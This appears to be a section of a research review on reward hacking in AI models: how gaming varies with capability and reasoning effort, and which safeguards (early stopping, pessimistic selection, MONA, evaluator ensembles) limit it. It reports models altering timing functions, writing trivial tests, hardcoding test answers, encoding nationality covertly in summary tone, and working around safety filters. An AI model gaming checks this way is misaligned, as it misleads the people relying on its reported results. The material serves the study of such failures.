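More time to work on a task can also make a trained model more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this meant raising the limit from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). All six models gamed more at high effort. If effort had no effect and each model were equally likely to game more or less, the chance of all six gaming more would be 1 in 64. But the effect was small, and the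 error bars overlapped for three of the models.

Gaming did not increase steadily with reasoning effort. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with high effort, so a little reasoning may have reduced gaming and more reasoning may have increased it again. Every model also gamed less at high effort in at least one situation. In the sales task, for example, more reasoning made the Claude models game less and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro game more.

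In Zhao and colleagues' programming tasks, longer searches for a better program did not reliably shrink the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, and the worst gaps often grew. The gap also persisted across all three search procedures, at between 43 and 48 points with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. A longer search has more chances to find both sound designs and programs that do well only on the visible tests.

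### Evidence from frontier models

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 hacked in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Roth and colleagues cite this figure, and Zhong and colleagues describe one method METR saw, which was to alter the timing function so the scoring program recorded a false time. RE-Bench tasks can be solved honestly, but where the score depends on speed, a false time can beat any honest result.

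*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small independent attempt to replicate METR's findings. According to a language model judge, o3 hacked in all ten runs of a task about optimizing training. Clarifying the instructions didn't reduce the hacking, but a different instruction that described the situation lowered it to three runs out of ten.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, checked whether models had solved computer security challenges by looking up the answers online. It found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3, and none for at least nine other models, including several older ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. But it gave the models different numbers of attempts and found only four cases, so this is weak evidence that more capable models game more.

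A comparison between generations of Claude suggests that more capable models do not always game more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model scored far higher than earlier models on many benchmarks. Yet it hacked impossible tasks at a lower rate than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, according to the online summary *Reward Hacking*.

| Impossible task | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
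|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No instruction against hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen | Instruction against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The largest differences are in the rows with an instruction against hacking. On the screen tasks, the instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 hack more, while Mythos Preview almost stopped hacking. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the newer model following instructions better.

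Rates in ordinary use look very different from rates on impossible tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored inside the company, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks while trying to finish the user's task. This figure covers breaches of safeguards rather than gaming of a score. Still, a low gaming rate in everyday use is compatible with a high one on impossible tasks. If a model games 20% of impossible tasks and nothing else, and one task in a thousand is impossible, it games 0.02% of all tasks.

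### How far feasibility explains the disagreement

For an agent that pursues the score, it matters whether honest work can score as high as gaming, not just whether the task is feasible. The traffic task was feasible, since a car can merge honestly, but merging could never earn as much proxy reward as stopping on the ramp.

| Experiment | What differed | Can honest work match gaming? | As capability rises |
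|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, average speed | Network size | No | True reward drops |
| Pan and colleagues, penalty for shooting | Network size | Mostly | No drop |
| Yao and colleagues, answer-aware reward | Model size | Mostly | Hacking falls |
| Yao and colleagues, outcome-only reward | Model size | Not on harmless questions | Hacking falls |
| Zhao and colleagues | Model | Yes | Gap shrinks |
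| Roth and colleagues | Model | In many games | No clear trend |
| Zhong and colleagues | Model | No | Cheating mostly rises |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Seldom | Gaming rises |
| Anthropic's impossible tasks | Model generation | No | Hacking falls |

Gaming clearly increases with capability only in experiments where honest work can't usually match the score from gaming. This fits the model in which an agent games when the hack's advantage in success outweighs its added drawbacks, because greater ability can remove that advantage only if honest work can earn the score.

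But feasibility does not explain why gaming fell with model size under the outcome-only reward, or from one Claude generation to the next on impossible tasks. If honest work always fails and the hack keeps getting easier, gaming can decline only if something else makes it less attractive. For the Claude models, a likely reason is that Anthropic changed the training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic attributed some of Sonnet 3.7's gaming of coding tests to training that had rewarded it. A developer that finds such a fault can correct it in the next model, which is usually also more capable.

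With the outcome-only reward, the starting point may matter because a larger model may already answer harmless questions well when reinforcement learning begins, and a limited training run may not undo this. The formula for the ideal optimizer would still predict more wrongful refusals if training continued with a weaker penalty.

Feasibility is also hard to establish for real tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems from a widely used set of 500 software tasks. These were the problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found that 59.4% had flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole set.

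Such flaws change what a comparison between models measures. If 16 of every 100 tasks are impossible, a model that can honestly solve half of the other 84 leaves 58 unsolved, of which 28% are impossible. A model that can honestly solve 95% of the 84 leaves about 20 unsolved, of which 79% are impossible. The stronger model has fewer tasks that give it a reason to game, but more ability would not help it solve most of them.

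Comparisons within a single model family hold the most fixed. Yao and colleagues found that gaming fell as model size increased within one family, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that it rose after reinforcement learning in all four before-and-after pairs they compared. Both changes make a model more capable, but reinforcement learning also directly rewards it for raising a score. This may explain the opposite results, although the tasks differed too. To separate the effects of size and reinforcement learning, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with the same reinforcement learning and test them, before and after, on both possible and impossible versions of the same tasks.

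## Which safeguards stop gaming from rising with optimization?

A safeguard can keep optimization weak enough that gaming stays rare, or it can change the scores so that gaming no longer scores higher than honest work. Suppose an agent initially produces a thousand honest solutions for every hack, and a hack scores 2 points more. By the formula for π_s, there are 0.001 · exp(2s) hacks per honest solution, so hacks become as common as honest solutions near s = 3.5. Holding s at 2 limits them to about 5 per 100 honest solutions. Halving the hack's lead to 1 point raises the value of s at which the two are equally common to 6.9. If the honest solution scores even slightly more than the hack, hacks become rarer relative to honest solutions as s rises.

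### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for their small decision problems. The designers supply θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops once its route has turned by more than 90° − θ from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, because continuing would lower at least one reward that could be the true one under that bound.

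The cleaning robot described earlier turned by 72 degrees when it ran out of idle time. Its proxy and true reward are 45 degrees apart. Designers who knew this would stop it at the turn, when its true reward was 1.8, before it fell to 1. If the owner valued the hall at 4 instead of 1, the true reward would be 10 degrees from the proxy and would keep rising after the turn, from 3.6 to 4. Designers who knew only that the angle was at most 45 degrees would still stop the robot at the turn and lose that gain.

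In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop in true reward in every run, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Some loss is unavoidable, because the true reward never fell in about four out of five runs, so stopping early could not help. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If θ is too low, the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule, and if θ is too high, the agent stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward, and recommend the method mainly when the true reward must not fall.

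### Choosing n

With best-of-n, designers limit optimization by choosing n. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the n at which the true reward stops rising. It can also tune the temperature in a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n outputs at random, favouring high scores. Both uses require a one-time calibration on outputs whose true reward the designers know. Both also assume that the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases, which is not always true.

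Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the corrected result, that the true reward changes direction no more often as n rises than it does along the proxy ranking. They also propose a test for whether a task needs a cap on n. On half of the labelled data, they check whether the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt are worse on average than all the answers. If so, they choose a cap using the same half, then measure its benefit on the other half. They tried this with 32 answers per prompt, from four language models on five tasks. The top answers were worse than average for only a few combinations of task and reward model, all in code generation.

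The amount of labelled data needed grows with n, because small pools rarely include the highest-scoring outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of answers can rule out a fall at some larger n. They used 128,000 answers to study n up to 256 on 500 mathematics problems, which was practical because a computer can check the answers.

A cap may also stop working when the evaluator's input changes. In the mathematics experiment, one reward model worked best at n = 64 when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answer, it worked best at n = 4, and accuracy had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256.

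### Pessimism about high scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call an algorithm scaling-monotonic if more computation does not make it worse. Their formal guarantee is the slightly weaker one that the true reward stays above a fixed bound once n is large enough, so an algorithm that starts above the bound can still decline towards it.

Best-of-n has no such guarantee, because a reward model can be accurate on average and still badly wrong about rare outputs. If it overrates 1 in n outputs by g, this adds only g²/n to its mean squared error, but best-of-n draws at least one of those outputs about 63% of the time. A reward model with a mean squared error of ε² can therefore overrate these outputs by as much as ε√n. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss of true reward under best-of-n can grow at about this rate.

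Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a penalty coefficient β and works as follows:

1. Draw n outputs from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (R̂ − λ)/β) over these outputs equals 1.
3. Give any output the weight w = max(0, (R̂ − λ)/β), so that outputs scoring below the cutoff have a weight of zero.
4. Draw n new outputs and go through them in order, accepting each with probability w/M, where M is the weight of an output with the highest possible score. Return the first accepted output, or one further draw if none is accepted.

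For large n, this approximately multiplies each output's base probability by w. The resulting policy maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the χ² divergence from the base policy. The χ² divergence penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. The weight rises linearly with the score, not exponentially as in π_s. If scores run from 0 to 1, no output can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as under the base policy.

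For example, suppose 90% of the base policy's outputs are failures that score 0, 9.9% are honest solutions that score 0.8, and 0.1% are hacks that score 1.

| Method | Failures | Honest solutions | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 0.5% | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| Best-of-5,000 | 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Pessimism, β = 0.1, large n | 17.8% | 81.2% | 1.0% |
| Pessimism, β = 0.01, large n | 0% | 97.0% | 3.0% |
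| Pessimism, β = 0.001, large n | 0% | 79.2% | 20.8% |

With β fixed, drawing more outputs no longer increases gaming. But hacks still score highest, so weakening the penalty by lowering β increases gaming, just as raising s does. At β = 0.0002, every output is a hack. The algorithm separates the amount of computation from the strength of optimization, and makes it safe to increase only the amount of computation.

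The strength of the guarantee depends on coverage, which is how likely the base policy already is to produce the outputs of the policy the designers want. If one in ten base outputs is a correct solution, a policy that gives only correct solutions makes them ten times as common, so its coverage coefficient C is 10. With β set to about ε/√C, the loss of true reward compared with the desired policy is at most a constant times √(C · ε²). In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The analysis assumes bounded rewards and measures ε² on the base policy's outputs. Designers seldom know C or ε, so they need some data on the true reward to choose β.

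Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic algorithm on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Microsoft's small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples per problem. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the base policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the two methods did about equally well, with best-of-n raising accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β for it but did not tune n for best-of-n. They suspect the benefit is small on such tasks because best-of-n is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

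### Penalizing unusual outputs

The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of individual outputs instead of limiting how common each can become. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are less accurate on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the proxy reward before applying best-of-n. The researchers consider Huang and colleagues' algorithm too conservative because it also limits unusual responses that are better.

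They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K problems and also tested it on two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus prediction error | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
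| Lowest prediction error only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution raised accuracy at n = 512 on all three sets, but accuracy still fell from its peak. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty.

A proof that caution improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified linear setting. The penalty also depends on hacks being unusual. In one example, it moved a wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000, probably because the answer lacked the required format. The penalty would miss a hack that looks like the base policy's ordinary work, and it might lower the rank of an original honest solution. Making the small network more accurate doesn't solve this. Larger versions predicted the features better but gave slightly lower final accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop to the larger networks also predicting unusual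 responses well.

### Shorter planning

Some hacks require early steps that are rewarded only later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to take those steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. This removes the incentive to set up a hack that is rewarded later, even if nobody would recognize the hack.

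Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but it did better on hidden tests.
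- **Reviewing loans.** The same model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.
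- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. With a long planning horizon, it blocked the camera with one box and scored with both. With MONA, it didn't.

In a fourth setting, an auction, agents under ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers expected, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

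MONA doesn't stop hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write the expected test answers directly into its program. Hacking also returned in the loan task when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen model finish each task and used its result as the approval. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary.

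An agent trained with MONA can't learn good plans whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that puzzled experts before it proved brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most hacks.

Planning one step further does not always increase the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe a choice between two three-step paths with total rewards of 91 and −91, where an agent that looks one step ahead chooses the better path but one that looks two steps ahead chooses the worse. This happens, for instance, if the rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on the first path and −1, 10 and −100 on the second. The first path's total minus the second's is then 2 after one step, −18 after two and 182 after three, so single crossing fails. If the first path were a hack, an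 agent would take it when planning one step ahead, avoid it at two and take it again at three. A short-sighted agent can therefore still carry out a long hack without planning it, although Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a planned one.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reexamined the box-pushing task. The agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA, where it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures only partly confirm the original result, because Heath took them from data released with the original code instead of repeating the full training.

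Heath's new experiments replaced the ideal approval signal with one learned from examples. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to hack, so these runs provide little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

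### Better evaluators

With a better evaluator, stronger optimization makes a hack less common only if the evaluator scores the hack below honest solutions. Otherwise, the better evaluator only delays the point at which gaming takes over. Similarly, more preference data can raise the peak true reward, but the true reward may still fall with further optimization.

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models score a hack 3, 3 and 0.5, and all score an honest solution 1. The hack wins if the scores are averaged, about 2.2 to 1, but loses if only the lowest score counts, 0.5 to 1. Using the lowest score works as long as at least one model gives the hack a low enough score. However, an honest solution can then lose because a single model mistakenly scores it too low.

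*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble was almost always better than a single reward model. Best-of-n showed no overoptimization when the researchers used the ensemble's lowest score or penalized disagreement between its models. Using the average score still led to overoptimization when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning with PPO, even the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one shared network with several output layers performed as well as a full ensemble, with less training time and memory.

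Ensembles can't remove mistakes that all their members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze the average of J judges whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 60% of σ², and adding more judges can't reduce it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab bound how much best-of-n overstates the quality of the selected answer, excluding errors that affect every answer to a prompt equally. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the bound is √(2v · log n), where v equals the error variance if the errors are normal. Five such judges have the same bound at n = 2,150 as one judge at n = 100. Averaging therefore allows a larger n for the same bound, but it doesn't stop the overstatement from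 growing with n.

Designers cannot detect a shared error from the judges' scores. If every judge overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better and the judges were right. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which such shared errors persisted in ensembles.

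Using a larger reward model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a hacked one. In the legal and compliance pairs, the hacked response has about the same length and structure as the good one but contains a flaw such as invented authority or missing caveats. Eight reward models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs. A model with 20 billion parameters reached 79.9%, below one with 3 billion (82.8%) and one with 8 billion (84.1%). Size did seem to help within the 20-billion-parameter model's family, where the 1.8-billion-parameter version reached 70.0%.

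Accuracy varies widely between types of hack. Another 3-billion-parameter model ranked the good response higher in every pair of one type, but in only 21% of the pairs where the hacked response left out caveats. Optimization can favor the hacks that a reward model gets wrong, so high average accuracy provides little protection.

HARVE edits a reward model without retraining it. It collects pairs of responses in which the model prefers a hack to a good response, and finds how the model's internal representations of the two differ. It then makes the final scoring layer less sensitive to those differences. On the types of hack that Liu and colleagues targeted, the edited model preferred the good response an average of 21 percentage points more often than the original did. HARVE requires examples of each targeted hack, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasts when an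 agent optimizes against the edited model.

### Delay or reversal

| Safeguard | If optimization becomes stronger |
|---|---|
| Early stopping, or a cap on n | Gaming can rise again once the limit is lifted |
| Pessimism | More samples do not raise gaming above a ceiling, but a weaker penalty can |
| MONA | The incentive for multi-step hacks is gone, but single-step hacks can still increase |
| Averaging evaluators | Gaming is delayed if the average still favours the hack |
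| Caution, lowest-score ensembles, HARVE | Gaming is reversed for hacks that now score below honest solutions, and at best delayed for others |

The difference matters when developers replace the base policy. In the opening example, a cap at s = 2 allowed about 5 hacks per 100 honest solutions. If a new model starts with ten times as many hacks per honest solution, the same cap allows 55, so the developers have to set it again. If the evaluator scores honest solutions above the hack, optimization makes hacks rarer relative to honest solutions, whatever the starting ratio. But if the new model finds a different hack that the evaluator overrates, gaming can rise again.
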